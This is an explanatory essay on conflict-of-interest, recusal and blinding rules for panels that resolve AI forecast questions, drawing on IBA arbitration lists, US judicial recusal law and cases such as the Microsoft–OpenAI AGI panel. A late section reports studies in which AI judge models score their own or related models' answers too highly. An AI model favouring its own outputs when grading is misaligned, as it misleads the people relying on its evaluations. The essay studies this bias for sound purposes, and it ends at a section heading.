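# Conflict-of-interest rules, recusal and blinding for judges of AI forecasts

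## Why panels judge AI forecasts, and how a judge's interests can matter

Conflict-of-interest rules for forecast judges are meant to keep a judge's job, money or public predictions from determining how they judge a forecast. Most forecasts don't need these rules because anyone can look up the answer. But some forecasts about AI can only be settled by people who weigh the evidence afterward, and the people best able to do that often work at AI companies, own shares in them, or have publicly predicted what will happen.

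A forecast question is a question about the future, written so that people can check the answers later. Metaculus, an online platform that collects and scores forecasts, runs two main kinds. A binary question ends in Yes or No, and forecasters give a probability of Yes. A range question ends in a number or a date, and forecasters spread their probability over the possible values. When someone settles the answer, the question "resolves" and the forecasters receive their scores. One common measure, the Brier score, is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, counting Yes as 1 and No as 0, so lower scores are better. The same 80% forecast of Yes scores 0.04 if the question resolves Yes and 0.64 if it resolves No, so whoever resolves the question has a lot of influence over which forecasters score well.

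Metaculus compares a question's resolution criteria to a legal contract, and its administrators follow the written text where they can. Where they can't, they resolve the question as "Ambiguous" if nobody can tell what happened, or "Annulled" if the facts are clear but the question's text doesn't cover them. Neither outcome affects anyone's score. Under Metaculus' *Question writing* guidelines, administrators reject any question likely to take them more than about fifteen minutes to resolve, unless it is important enough, and question writers may not give themselves the power to resolve their own questions. For a few unusually important questions, the platform names a "Resolution Council", a person or group that decides the outcome.

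A panel is a group appointed to decide, after the fact, how a forecast question resolves. Its members are called panelists, and its decision is called the verdict.

### Why looking it up is sometimes not enough

Many of the milestones people most want to forecast have no agreed test. The standard example is artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches people across most intellectual work. Musser (2026), in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, notes that the term's meaning has shifted since only technical papers used it. In September 2026, after OpenAI released its model GPT-6 Astra, Nvidia's chief executive Jensen Huang declared that AGI had arrived, and OpenAI's president Greg Brockman said much the same. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that neither man offered a definition, a test or a threshold. Both also had a commercial interest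 in the claim, since Nvidia sells AI chips and OpenAI sells the model.

A forecast question can be ambiguous even when it specifies a number. On ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark in which AI agents must work out the rules of unfamiliar environments, Astra scored 62.7% with the organisers' standard software and 99.9% with an adapter that preserved the model's reasoning between requests. A question about whether any model would pass 90% could resolve as yes or no, depending on which run counts.

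Waiting for an announcement does not help much either. Metaculus' *Question checklist* advises against criteria that depend on a person or group saying particular words. OpenAI, for example, had set itself the goal of building an "automated research intern" by September 2026, meaning a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction. That month it announced that it had succeeded, by its own metrics (Fortune, 2026). Gear Live's *OpenAI Says It Built an 'Automated Research Intern'* (2026) pointed out that OpenAI had chosen the goal, defined it, measured the results and graded itself. Part of the evidence was that OpenAI's research organisation used 3.1 workdays of AI agents' effort for every workday of human labour. eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* (2026) interprets this as a measure of how much work the company hands to agents, which leaves open how many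 researchers those agents could replace. That interpretation seems right, but others are possible, and OpenAI is an interested lab, meaning an AI company whose money, standing or claims depend on the verdict. Companies have sometimes accepted the need for independent judges. In 2025, Microsoft and OpenAI agreed to let independent experts verify any declaration of AGI. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) describes that clause's history and apparent end.

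Other questions need a judge because they concern what AI could do, whether or not anyone has made it do so. The organisers of the AI Forecasting Resolution Council, a group of volunteer AI researchers, gave the example of the board game Othello. Suppose someone in 2000 had forecast that by 2020 a program would reach superhuman Othello purely by playing against itself. That forecaster was very plausibly right about the technology, but read strictly, the forecast failed because, according to the organisers, nobody had built the program. To score the forecast on what the technology could do, a judge has to decide how an experiment that was never run would have turned out.

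Benchmarks can also fall out of use. Forecasters relied heavily on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software problems from real projects. According to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, the median respondent to one survey expected a top score of 88% by the end of 2025, and the actual figure was 80.9%. In February 2026 OpenAI, which had built the set, stopped reporting scores on it and urged other developers to stop too. Its *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that one of its models could not reliably solve, of which 59.4% had serious flaws in their tests or descriptions. Every leading model that OpenAI examined could also reproduce some of the official fixes or problem texts from memory. Anyone with an open question on the 2027 score now has less data to resolve it and less reason to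 care about the answer.

Other questions in the same survey had smaller problems of this kind. One, on whether OpenAI would raise its rating of its models' persuasiveness, ended without an answer because OpenAI dropped the category. Another, on a set of seven machine-learning tasks, was resolved using a run that covered five. *Types of specification problems in forecasting* explains that long horizons make such problems worse, because the world has more time to change and a news outlet named as the source may close. Metaculus lets its administrators replace a source that no longer exists with a functional equivalent, but someone still has to decide what counts as equivalent.

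A reader's comment under *Ambiguity in prediction market resolution is harmful* gives the best argument against simply writing tighter criteria. The more detailed the rules become, the more likely they are to drift away from the headline question that people wanted answered. Human judgment keeps a question close to its purpose, but it gives judges discretion, and their interests can affect how they use it.

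### Three jobs for a panel

A panel's simplest job is deciding whether an event happened. The panel answers Yes or No, usually by majority vote, and one panelist's slight bias can change the verdict when the case is close.

Estimating a quantity involves choices that readers may not notice. In early 2026, the AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, measured how fast AI had moved compared with its predictions. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) puts the overall pace at about 65% of the scenario's. Averaging over the individual predictions instead gave a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. The group preferred the lower figure because seven of the fifteen predictions concerned computing power and would have dominated the average. That reason is sensible, and it led to the less flattering number, but a grader who wanted to look right could have chosen the other method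 and defended it credibly. Some of the inputs were also guesses, such as the size of the largest training run, which the group says is extremely uncertain.

When panelists estimate a quantity, how far one of them can move the result depends on how the panel combines the estimates. If one of nine panelists raises an estimate from 50 to 95, the average rises by five points, while the median rises at most to the next estimate above it.

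A panel may also rate the quality of a forecaster's reasoning, separately from whether the forecast came true. Epoch AI did this informally for Cybench, a cybersecurity benchmark on which the median forecast was 62% and the result was 82%. After reading a few dozen written rationales, its analyst attributed the miss partly to forecasters who ignored existing trends and partly to forecasters who thought labs would be reluctant to publish high scores. When judges rate a person's argument, they can be influenced by friendship or rivalry with that person, and by the ordinary tendency to find an argument better when they already agree with it.

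### A panel of nine

In a hypothetical case, a panel of nine decides by majority in January 2031 whether, by the end of 2030, an AI system could do the work of a leading lab's best researchers. One lab claims that its system can.

- One panelist works at the lab claiming the milestone.
- One works at a rival lab.
- One used to work at the claiming lab and kept shares in it.
- One publicly forecast yes.
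- One publicly forecast no.
- Four have no ties beyond index funds, which hold small slices of hundreds of companies.

The question has most of the difficulties already described. It asks what a system *could* do, "best researchers" has no official definition, and the lab that wants the answer to be yes holds much of the evidence.

A conflict of interest is a tie or stake that could lead a panelist to decide on grounds other than the evidence. Five of the nine panelists have one. The first three have a financial or professional conflict, and the two forecasters have a staked position, meaning a forecast, bet or public statement of their own on the matter to be judged. It isn't always obvious which answer a stake favors. The rival's employee probably gains from a no, but might welcome a yes if the rival has an equally good system waiting.

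A conflict of interest describes a panelist's situation and doesn't imply misconduct. The panelist employed by the lab making the claim may weigh the evidence fairly, but outsiders will still doubt a yes vote from them. One of the four panelists with no ties to the lab may privately loathe it and vote no out of spite, without anyone suspecting bias. Because nobody can inspect a motive, rules mostly address the appearance of bias rather than actual bias. The usual tool is the reasonable observer test, which depends on whether an informed outsider would doubt the panelist's impartiality, whatever the panelist believes.

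Bias also differs from random error, which is honest misjudgment that is as likely to favor one side as the other. If each of nine panelists independently has an 80% chance of being right, whichever answer is true, the majority will be right about 98% of the time because their errors mostly cancel. Adding panelists who share a bias doesn't help, because their errors favor the same side instead of canceling.

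Forecasters who expect a panel to be biased will adjust their forecasts to account for it. titotal's *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* gives an example prompted by the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, a standing survey of AI experts. A forecaster thinks rapid AI progress is 23% likely, and expects a panel to recognise it 90% of the time when it happens and to report it wrongly 20% of the time when it doesn't. The chance of a "rapid" verdict is then 0.23 × 0.9 + 0.77 × 0.2, or about 36%. If the panel instead errs 10% of the time in either direction, the chance is about 28%. A sensible forecast of the verdict is therefore about 5 percentage points higher than a sensible forecast of rapid progress even when the error rates are equal, and about 13 points higher with the biased panel.

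Organisers have four main safeguards against these problems. Disclosure means telling the organiser, and usually the public, about ties and staked positions. It lets others discount a vote or object to a panelist, but it doesn't remove the tie. Recusal means a panelist withdraws from a question because of a conflict. It removes the suspect vote, but also that person's expertise, and it misses any bias that comes without a visible tie. Blinding withholds information that could sway the judgment, such as who made a forecast, but it can't hide what panelists can guess or already know, including their own employer. Published reasons let outsiders check the argument against the evidence, though a biased panelist can often write a decent argument for the side they favoured from the start.

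### How often one vote decides

On a panel of nine, a single conflicted panelist's vote decides the verdict only when the other eight split four to four. If those eight vote independently and each is equally likely to say yes or no, there are 2^8 = 256 equally likely ways for them to vote, and C(8,4) = 70 of those split four to four. The chance that the conflicted panelist's vote decides the verdict is therefore 70/256, or about 27%.

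That is the chance that one panelist's vote changes the verdict. Replacing one of these undecided panelists with someone who always votes yes raises the chance of a yes verdict by half that amount, from 50% to about 64%, because the undecided panelist would have voted yes half the time anyway.

If each of the other eight judges votes yes with probability *p*, the chance of an even split is 70 × *p*^4 × (1 − *p*)^4, which falls as *p* moves away from one half.

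| Chance that each of the other eight votes yes | Chance that the ninth vote is pivotal |
|---|---|
| 50% | 27% |
| 60% | 23% |
| 70% | 14% |
| 80% | 4.6% |
| 90% | 0.5% |

The table applies equally to a lean towards no. A modest lean barely reduces the ninth vote's influence, while a strong one makes that vote almost irrelevant. Conflicts therefore do the most damage on close questions, which are the ones panels exist to decide.

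Independence is a strong assumption, because panelists read the same evidence and tend to vote alike. An organiser who has no idea which way the eight will lean might treat every value of *p*, the chance that each panelist votes yes, as equally likely. Every count of yes votes from zero to eight is then equally likely, so the chance of a four-four split drops to one in nine, about 11%.

Conflicts can also add up or offset each other. Suppose all five conflicted panelists vote with their apparent interests. The claiming lab's employee, the shareholder and the yes forecaster vote yes, while the rival's employee and the no forecaster vote no. Yes then needs only two votes from the four panelists without conflicts. If each of those four is equally likely to vote either way, yes wins 11 times in 16, or about 69% of the time. The opposing interests cancel most of the bias, but the one extra yes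 vote counts for more because so few unconflicted votes remain.

All of these calculations count only a panelist's own vote. But the claiming lab's employee may be the only panelist who has used the system, and the others will listen. If that employee always votes yes and persuades one otherwise undecided colleague to do the same, a yes verdict needs only three of the other seven votes, and its probability rises to about 77%. An organiser who bars a conflicted panelist from voting therefore still has to decide whether that panelist may speak.

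## Jobs, shares and payments: which financial ties count

An organiser needs to know how serious a panelist's financial tie is before deciding whether that person may vote or speak. A salary from the lab whose claim the panel is judging and three of that lab's shares in a retirement account are both financial ties. A rule that treats them alike will either let the lab's employee judge or exclude many people who know the subject.

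A workable procedure has five steps:

1. For each question, list who gains from a yes and who gains from a no. Include the lab making the claim, its close rivals, and any company that owns a large part of either or has a contract that depends on the answer.
2. Ask each panelist about every tie to those companies: jobs, job offers, shares, options, consulting fees, grants and bets. Ask the same about their spouse and close family.
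3. Estimate how much better off the panelist would be after one verdict than after the other.
4. Give each tie one of four grades. It may bar the panelist outright, bar them unless everyone concerned agrees, allow them to serve once they have disclosed it, or be too small to mention.
5. Repeat the exercise whenever something changes, until the panel has published its verdict. A panelist who gets a job offer from the lab halfway through has a new tie.

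The four grades come from international arbitration, where companies and governments take disputes to private judges, called arbitrators, whom they often choose themselves.

### The arbitrators' four lists

The International Bar Association (IBA), a worldwide lawyers' organisation, first published guidelines on arbitrators' conflicts in 2004. The current version, IBA (2024), sorts common situations into four colour-coded lists.

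The non-waivable red list covers conflicts so serious that the arbitrator can't serve even if both sides want them to, because nobody may judge their own case. An arbitrator with a tie on the waivable red list may serve only if both sides, the other arbitrators and the institution running the case know about it, and both sides expressly agree. The arbitrator must disclose orange-list ties, and a side that doesn't object within 30 days of the disclosure has accepted the arbitrator. Green-list ties are harmless, and the arbitrator need not mention them.

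The lists are examples, and the IBA's version of the reasonable observer test, a general standard, overrides them. The table gives the main items on money and employment, each with its nearest equivalent on a panel that judges AI forecasts.

| IBA list | Item | Tie in arbitration | Equivalent on an AI forecast panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-waivable red | 1.1 | Employee of a party | Works at the lab whose claim the panel is judging |
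| Non-waivable red | 1.2 | Manager, director or controller of a party | Sits on the lab's board |
| Non-waivable red | 1.3 | Significant financial or personal interest in a party or the outcome | Has much of their wealth in the lab's shares, or a large bet on the question |
| Non-waivable red | 1.4 | Advises a party for significant income | Earns a large part of their income consulting for the lab |
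| Waivable red | 2.2.1 | Any shares in a privately held party | Owns any OpenAI shares, as of December 2026 |
| Waivable red | 2.3.1 | Advises a party without significant income | Sits on an unpaid advisory group at the lab |
| Waivable red | 2.3.6 | Employer has a significant commercial relationship with a party | Works at an institute with a large contract from the lab |
| Waivable red | 2.3.8 | Close relative has a significant interest in a party | Is married to someone with a large stake in the lab |
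| Orange | 3.4.1 | Material holding in a publicly listed party | Owns a large block of Anthropic or Microsoft shares |
| Orange | 3.3.2 | Former employee or partner of a party | Used to work at the lab and has kept no shares |
| Orange | 3.1.1, 3.1.6 | Advised a party, or was its expert, on an unrelated matter in the past three years | Tested one of the lab's models for a fee two years ago |
| Green | 4.4.2 | Insignificant holding in a publicly listed party | Owns a few Anthropic shares |

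Arbitration's waiver rule is awkward to apply to forecasting. The two sides in an arbitration can sign a waiver, but a forecast question may have thousands of forecasters, some of whom will score better with a yes and others with a no, and they can't all consent. The nearest substitute is probably to have an organiser with no stake in the answer grant or refuse the waiver in public before the panel sees any evidence.

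The lists also don't define the words that are hardest to interpret. Item 1.3 refers to a "significant" interest, item 3.4.1 to a "material" holding and item 4.4.2 to an "insignificant" one. The IBA deliberately left these terms undefined because it considers further definition counterproductive. That may work for arbitrators, who have institutions and courts to settle arguments about what "material" means. A forecasting organiser usually has neither, so it will have to set numerical thresholds.

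### Which labs' shares trade publicly

Item 2.2.1 covers even a single share in a private company, while a small holding in a listed company is on the green list. This is probably because private shares mostly belong to founders, staff and early investors, who can't easily sell them and are often close to the business. How a panelist's shares are classified therefore depends on whether the lab has gone public.

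Anthropic's shares began trading on the Nasdaq on November 19, 2026, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026), and the price briefly valued the company at more than $2 trillion. OpenAI is still private. In September its chief executive, Sam Altman, ruled out a listing this year, as Chen (2026) reported in *Sam Altman says OpenAI won't file for IPO this year*. A listing is now expected in the first half of 2027, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (2026). Microsoft, which owns a large part of OpenAI, and Google's parent company, Alphabet, have been public for decades.

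So on November 18 a single Anthropic share put its owner on the waivable red list, and on November 19 the same share was on the green one. For one share, that hardly matters. But a former employee with a material holding, say $2 million, could have moved from waivable red to orange overnight with exactly the same stake in the company's success. (Item 1.3 would still bar them if $2 million were most of what they owned.)

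Going public doesn't let everyone sell their shares immediately, either. *An important barometer for investors' AI appetite* (Dina, 2026) reports that Anthropic's staff could sell 10% of their shares on the first day. Someone who can't yet sell the other 90% is in much the same position as an owner of private shares, so a panel should probably treat shares as private until their owner can sell them.

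### The stricter American rule

Federal judges in the United States work under a much simpler rule. Section 455 of the U.S. Code's *Judiciary and Judicial Procedure* title disqualifies a judge who knowingly has a financial interest in a party, and defines that interest as ownership "however small", so one share is enough. Shares belonging to the judge's spouse, or to a minor child living at home, count as well. So does being a director, adviser or other active participant in a party's affairs. The parties can't waive these disqualifications.

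The main exception is for investment funds. A judge may own part of a mutual fund that holds a party's shares, unless the judge helps manage the fund. Without this exception, an ordinary pension could disqualify a judge from cases involving most large companies.

The law was less strict before Congress rewrote the section in 1974. The 1948 version referred to a "substantial interest". The stricter wording avoids arguments about how large an interest must be to count, but it also removes judges whom hardly anyone would suspect of bias. In *Cement Antitrust Litigation*, Judge Muecke withdrew because his wife owned stock in a party, although he wrote that he felt no conflict and saw no appearance of impropriety.

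In 1988 Congress added an exception for situations like this. If a judge has already spent substantial time on a case when the interest is discovered, the judge can stay on the case if the judge or family member sells the interest, provided the outcome couldn't have substantially affected it.

Even a clear rule needs someone to check that people follow it. *Ethics. To recuse or not?* recounts a *Wall Street Journal* investigation which found that between 2010 and 2018 more than 130 federal judges failed to withdraw from 685 cases involving companies whose stock they or their families owned. Some judges blamed flawed internal procedures. Others hadn't realised that their spouse's shares counted, or thought that an account run by a money manager was exempt. AI researchers with several brokerage accounts would make the same mistakes. The number of missed withdrawals doesn't show whether the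 shares changed any decisions, but it does show that asking people to police themselves works badly even when the rule is clear.

### Which approach suits AI panels

A federal court can normally give a case to another judge with similar training. A panel on frontier AI has fewer replacements. Suppose 30 people in the world are well qualified to judge a question, and 24 of them own at least one share in an interested lab. Under the American rule, only six could serve, too few for a panel of nine. If 12 of the 24 own only trivial amounts, a rule that allows trivial holdings would leave 18.

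For a field in which most experts hold some stake, the IBA's graded approach is the better starting point. It needs two changes.

The worst ties should disqualify a judge automatically, as under the American rule. Current employees, directors and well-paid consultants of the lab making the claim should not judge it, and neither should anyone with a bet on the question. Any directly owned private shares in that lab should count as a serious tie, whatever they are worth, because outsiders can't easily check the valuation.

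The second is to replace "material" and "insignificant" with dollar amounts. An organiser might ignore listed holdings worth less than $10,000, require disclosure up to $100,000, and ask anyone who holds more to sell or stand down. These amounts are arbitrary, but fixing them in advance prevents each side from arguing for whichever definition keeps its preferred panelist. Broad index funds can be exempt, as they are in American courts, but a fund that holds only AI companies shouldn't be, since its owner has much the same interest as someone who bought the shares directly.

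Panelists who sell their shares should do so before they see any evidence. If they sell later, they might exploit what they have learned, and the sale would also give other investors a clue about the likely verdict.

### Former staff, spouses, grants and rivals

Item 3.3.2 puts former employees on the orange list with no time limit, so someone who left a lab eight years ago is treated the same as someone who left in August, though most observers would worry more about the second. The date of departure usually matters less than any ties the person kept. If they kept shares, the rules on shares also apply. Some may also have signed a promise not to criticise the company, which would make it hard to write honest reasons for a verdict against it. An organiser should ask about such promises separately, because panelists might not think of them as financial ties.

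The IBA and the American statute treat spouses differently. Under the IBA's items 2.2.2 and 2.3.8, a significant interest held by a close relative, including a sibling, parent or life partner, is a serious conflict that the parties can waive. The American statute treats even one share owned by a spouse as the judge's own. For a forecast panel, it seems sensible to count a spouse's or partner's money as the panelist's own, since couples commonly share finances, and to ask only whether siblings or parents work for an interested lab or own a large part of it.

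Consulting is fairly easy to grade because the IBA has four items for it, which depend on whether the work is current, how well it pays and whether it concerned the same matter. Grants have no item of their own. The closest is 2.3.6, on an employer's commercial relationship with a party, which roughly describes a university group that depends on a lab for money or free computing time. Grading a grant is easier if you know what share of the group's budget it supplies and whether the lab will decide on renewal after the verdict. A professor who gets 40% of the group's budget from a lab and is waiting to hear about next year has a stronger reason to please it than one whose one-off grant ended two years ago.

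Rival labs fit the lists less well, because a rival isn't a party. The IBA's general standards, however, allow anyone with a direct economic interest in the decision to count as one. Under the American statute, owning any part of a party disqualifies a judge, while any other interest does so only if the outcome could substantially affect it. The rival's employee on the panel of nine is therefore a borderline case. If the question is whether one named lab was first to reach a milestone, and the rival claims to have got there first, then the rival has as much at stake as the claimant, and its employee should stand down too. If the question is whether any lab has reached the milestone, the rival's interest is weaker and could favor either answer.

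### What a biased vote is worth

The third step of the procedure is to estimate the panelist's gain. Suppose a panelist owns $2 million of a lab's shares, and a yes verdict would raise the share price by 1% compared with a no, making the panelist $20,000 better off. If each of the other eight panelists is equally likely to vote yes or no, the panelist's vote decides the verdict about 27.3% of the time. The expected gain from voting yes instead of no is therefore $20,000 × 0.273, or about $5,500.

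Even that overstates the gain from being biased. Compared with having no fixed view, always voting yes adds only half as much, about $2,700.

The same method can compare other ties:

| Tie | Difference between a yes and a no | Expected gain from a yes vote |
|---|---|---|
| $10,000 of shares, price moves 1% | $100 | $27 |
| $2 million of shares, price moves 1% | $20,000 | $5,500 |
| 5,000 prediction-market contracts paying $1 each on a yes | $5,000 | $1,400 |

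A prediction market lets people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens. The IBA's lists don't mention such markets; the closest item is 1.3, on a significant interest in the outcome. These contracts seem to deserve a much stricter rule than shares, because their whole value depends on the verdict. Someone with 5,000 contracts, which might have cost $2,000, has the same incentive as someone with $500,000 of shares. Nobody needs to hold such contracts to be an expert on AI, so a flat ban would do the panel very little harm.

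The ban should cover trading in both contracts and shares from the day a panelist accepts the job. A panelist who learns the verdict before publication can profit from it without having influenced it. The 27% in the calculation doesn't reduce this risk, because the profit doesn't depend on casting the deciding vote.

For shares, though, the 1% in the example is a high estimate. At a valuation of $2 trillion, a 1% rise is $20 billion. It is hard to imagine a forecasting panel's verdict adding that much to a company's value, since investors will usually have seen the evidence months earlier. By the afternoon of Anthropic's first day of trading, its shares had fallen about 17%, from a high of $114.99 to around $95. An owner would hardly notice the effect of most verdicts, if they had one, among swings of that size.

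Loyalty to an employer may therefore matter more than share prices on most questions. An employee who votes that their company's headline achievement doesn't count will have to face colleagues who worked on it and managers who announced it. The consequences are hard to value in dollars, but they can easily outweigh a few thousand dollars. If someone earns $1 million a year and thinks a no vote raises their chance of losing a year's pay by one percentage point, the expected loss is $10,000. If the panel publishes individual votes, the employee runs this risk whether or not their vote decides the outcome. People who left a lab long ago and have no financial stake in it can be influenced in a similar way if their reputation was built on its success.

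This is a reason to treat jobs as more serious conflicts than shares, and to be suspicious of a conflict form that has a detailed table for investments but only one line for employment.

### When billions depended on a panel

Far more money would have depended on the verdict of one panel on AI. On October 28, 2025, Microsoft and OpenAI announced a new agreement under which an "independent expert panel" would verify any declaration by OpenAI that it had achieved AGI (OpenAI, 2025).

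OpenAI would keep paying Microsoft a share of its revenue until the panel verified AGI. Microsoft would keep its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods until then or through 2030, whichever came first. Its exclusive right to offer OpenAI's models through its own cloud service also lasted until AGI.

Microsoft's share of OpenAI's revenue was 20%, according to a CNBC source cited by Quartz (2026). For every $1 billion that OpenAI earned, a yes from the panel would eventually have saved it $200 million. Microsoft would have lost those payments but, as the owner of about 27% of OpenAI, would have had a claim on roughly $54 million of the saving, leaving it with a net loss of about $146 million. OpenAI's other shareholders therefore stood to gain from a yes and Microsoft from a no, even though Microsoft's stake in OpenAI was worth about $135 billion. A conflict form that asked panelists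 only whether they owned shares in "the companies" would not have shown which answer would benefit them.

The total at stake is less certain. The news site The Information reported in May 2026 that the companies had since capped the payments at $38 billion. Business Chief's *OpenAI Caps Microsoft Revenue Share at US$38bn* reports that the cap could save OpenAI an estimated $97 billion through 2030. Together, these figures imply that uncapped payments would have totaled about $135 billion, so a yes verdict partway through could plausibly have been worth tens of billions. Reuters said in *OpenAI, Microsoft agree to cap revenue-sharing at $38b* (2026) that it could not immediately verify the report of the cap.

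The public knew little about the panel for a decision of that size. The Decoder's *Microsoft and OpenAI set their own rules for AGI* pointed out that the companies hadn't said who would sit on it, what criteria it would use or what they meant by AGI. Willison recounts that an earlier contract had reportedly defined AGI as systems able to generate about $100 billion in profit. In February 2026 the companies said that their contractual definition and process were unchanged, but didn't describe either. No list of members or criteria seems to have appeared.

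The secrecy is easier to defend for a contract than it would be for a forecast. Microsoft and OpenAI could presumably inspect the panelists' ties, and their own money was at risk. But forecasters on a public question that relied on this panel's verdict would have had to trust judges whose names, employers and investments they couldn't look up. OpenAI also controlled when the process started, since the panel's job was to verify a declaration that only OpenAI could make. A question on whether AGI would arrive by a certain date could have resolved as no simply because OpenAI found it convenient to wait.

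Under the agreement that Microsoft (2026) announced on April 27, OpenAI's payments are now "independent of OpenAI's technology progress" and continue through 2030 at the same percentage, up to a total cap. Microsoft's licence to OpenAI's models and products runs through 2032 and is no longer exclusive.

According to Business Chief, the change gave both companies more financial certainty. It also removed the conflict more thoroughly than any recusal rule could have, because panelists who own OpenAI shares have little reason to favour a yes verdict once it no longer triggers a payment. A forecasting organiser can't rewrite other people's contracts, but it can check whether any contract, bonus or prize depends on its panel's verdict, and can refuse to let the verdict be used to trigger payments.

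### Who chose the Olympiad graders

Smaller conflicts arise when a lab picks the people who mark its work. In July 2025 OpenAI announced that an experimental model had reached the gold-medal standard on that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for secondary-school students. The model wrote its proofs in ordinary language. In the statement that Willison reproduces, OpenAI said three former Olympiad medalists had graded each proof independently and then agreed unanimously on the scores, which totaled 35 points out of 42.

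Scientific American notes that the model's score of 35 was the minimum for gold. The model got full marks on five problems and none on the sixth, so losing a single point on any of the five proofs would have meant a silver. A slightly generous grader could therefore have decided the result.

Google DeepMind's system achieved the same score. Thang Luong, a DeepMind researcher, objected that OpenAI's proofs hadn't been graded under the Olympiad's official guidelines, according to TechRepublic's *Did OpenAI Win Gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad?* Luong worked for a direct rival and had an interest in the comparison, but the objection is fair. Under official marking, the lab doesn't choose the graders or decide how many points to deduct for a flawed step. OpenAI's three graders may have been excellent and honest, but an outsider would still want to know how the company found them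 and whether it paid them.

OpenAI reduced the problem by posting the proofs online. Any mathematician could grade them again, so nobody had to rely on the graders' independence. That worked because a proof contains all the evidence needed to judge it. A panel deciding whether a system can do the work of a lab's best researchers will often depend on internal records that only the lab can provide, and the choice of judges then matters much more.

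### AI models as judges

An organiser who can't find enough unconflicted experts might consider using AI models instead. A model owns no shares, but most of the strongest models come from companies with an interest in AI milestones. The natural comparison in the IBA's lists is item 1.1, because a model from the lab making the claim is in roughly the same position as that lab's employee.

*Play Favorites* (Spiliopoulou, Fogliato, Burnsky and colleagues, 2025) measured one version of this bias, the tendency of models to prefer their own writing. It compared the scores of nine AI judges with those of human experts on more than 5,000 answers, to separate favouritism from cases where a model's answers really were better. Some judges, including OpenAI's GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, still scored their own answers too highly. They also favoured answers from other models in the same family,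 which is closer to the worry about a maker's products.

The bias can extend to models from other companies. In *Preference Leakage* (2025), Li, Sun, Huang and colleagues trained models on a judge model's output and found that the judge favoured those models. An organiser who checks only the company name on each model could miss such a tie, because developers don't always disclose whose output they trained on.

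Apparent favouritism is sometimes justified because the model's own answer is better. Chen, Wei, Zhu and colleagues (2025) identified such cases in *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* by using mathematics, factual and coding questions with checkable answers. Stronger models were generally better judges. They favoured their own wrong answers less often because they made fewer mistakes, but when they did get an answer wrong, they were especially prone to prefer it. Reasoning at length before judging reduced this problem.

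These experiments tested models that their makers have since replaced, and newer ones may behave differently. More importantly, the experiments measured whether a model favours text written by itself or by related models. That is directly relevant to a panel that rates forecasters' written reasoning, especially if some forecasters are AI systems or used one to help them write. It is weaker evidence about whether a Claude model would be too quick to accept that Anthropic had reached a milestone, because that bias would be towards a company rather than a familiar writing style.

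An organiser can test for that loyalty by giving the model the same evidence twice, once with the claiming lab's name and once with a rival's, and checking whether the verdict changes. The organiser can repeat this hundreds of times before the real question comes up. Nobody can run this test properly on a human panelist, who will remember the first version.

Until a model has passed such a test, it is safest to keep models made by labs with a stake in the answer out of the vote and use the others as advisers to a human panel. Filling all nine seats with copies of one model would be a mistake even if its maker had no stake, because the copies would share most of their errors and their majority would be little more reliable than a single vote.

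## Panelists who have forecast the outcome or argued about it in public

One of the nine panelists has publicly forecast yes, and another has publicly forecast no. They may have no financial stake in any lab, but each would presumably like to have been right. Treating them like shareholders would still be a mistake, because the same rule would exclude most of the people worth asking.

A researcher can sell shares without losing any knowledge of AI, but can't get rid of an opinion that way. Experts form opinions through their work, so someone who has studied AI agents for ten years will have a view on how quickly they improve, and has probably stated it in a paper, a talk or a survey. That view may rest on good evidence, whereas owning shares in a lab is not evidence about whether the lab's system works.

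Having forecast an outcome or argued about it in public can bias a panelist in two ways. The panelist has a motive to reach a matching verdict if it would improve their score, win them a bet or spare them embarrassment. Their earlier position can also affect how they read the evidence, even when everyone else has forgotten it. An organiser can remove much of the motive by changing who judges which question. The effect on reading evidence is harder to remove, because a panelist who never wrote down a forecast may hold the same belief.

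### Opinions on an issue and positions on a case

The IBA guidelines distinguish opinions about a general issue from positions on the dispute itself. Item 4.1.1, on the green list of harmless ties, covers an arbitrator who has given a legal opinion, for example in a law review article, on an issue that also arises in the arbitration, as long as the opinion didn't focus on the case. Under item 3.4.2, on the orange list, an arbitrator who "has publicly advocated a position on the case" must disclose it.

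CMS's *2024 IBA Guidelines on Conflicts of Interest in International Arbitration* (2024), a law firm's summary, lists item 3.4.2 among the main changes in the latest revision. The item now mentions social media and professional networking sites as well as papers and speeches. That matters for AI because researchers do much of their arguing about it online.

Applied to AI forecasts, the line might look like this:

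| What the panelist has said or done | Nearest IBA item | Suggested treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Said that "timelines are short" | 4.1.1, green | May serve |
| Argued that benchmarks exaggerate what AI can do | 4.1.1, green | May serve |
| Published a 70% forecast for the same milestone and date | 3.4.2, orange | Must disclose it |
| Posted that the lab's demonstration was obviously fake | 3.4.2, orange | Must disclose it, and should expect a challenge |
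| Gave the lab an expert opinion on whether its system qualifies | 2.1.1, waivable red | Stands down unless the organiser grants a waiver |
| Bet on the exact question | 1.3, non-waivable red if the bet is significant | May not serve |

The third row is the hardest to classify because the IBA was thinking of a dispute that already exists, whereas a researcher may have predicted in 2024 that AI would match the best human researchers by 2030, years before anyone wrote a forecast question about it. A workable test is whether the earlier statement, taken at face value, already answers the question. The prediction about 2030 does, but "timelines are short" is compatible with either a yes or a no.

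The third and fourth rows also differ in timing. A person who gave a 70% chance in 2027 hadn't seen the evidence from 2030 and couldn't have prejudged it. Someone who has publicly called the demonstration fake has already judged the main evidence and would have to retract that judgment to vote yes. The second person seems the worse choice for the panel, even though only the first made a forecast.

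General opinions aren't neutral either. Epoch AI found that survey respondents who expected human-level AI before 2030 tended to make more aggressive forecasts of benchmark scores than those who expected it later. This correlation doesn't show that the first group would misread a published score, but it suggests that an organiser could often guess a panelist's specific forecasts from their general views. A rule about specific statements would then partly reward people for having kept quiet.

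### How the line has fared in real disputes

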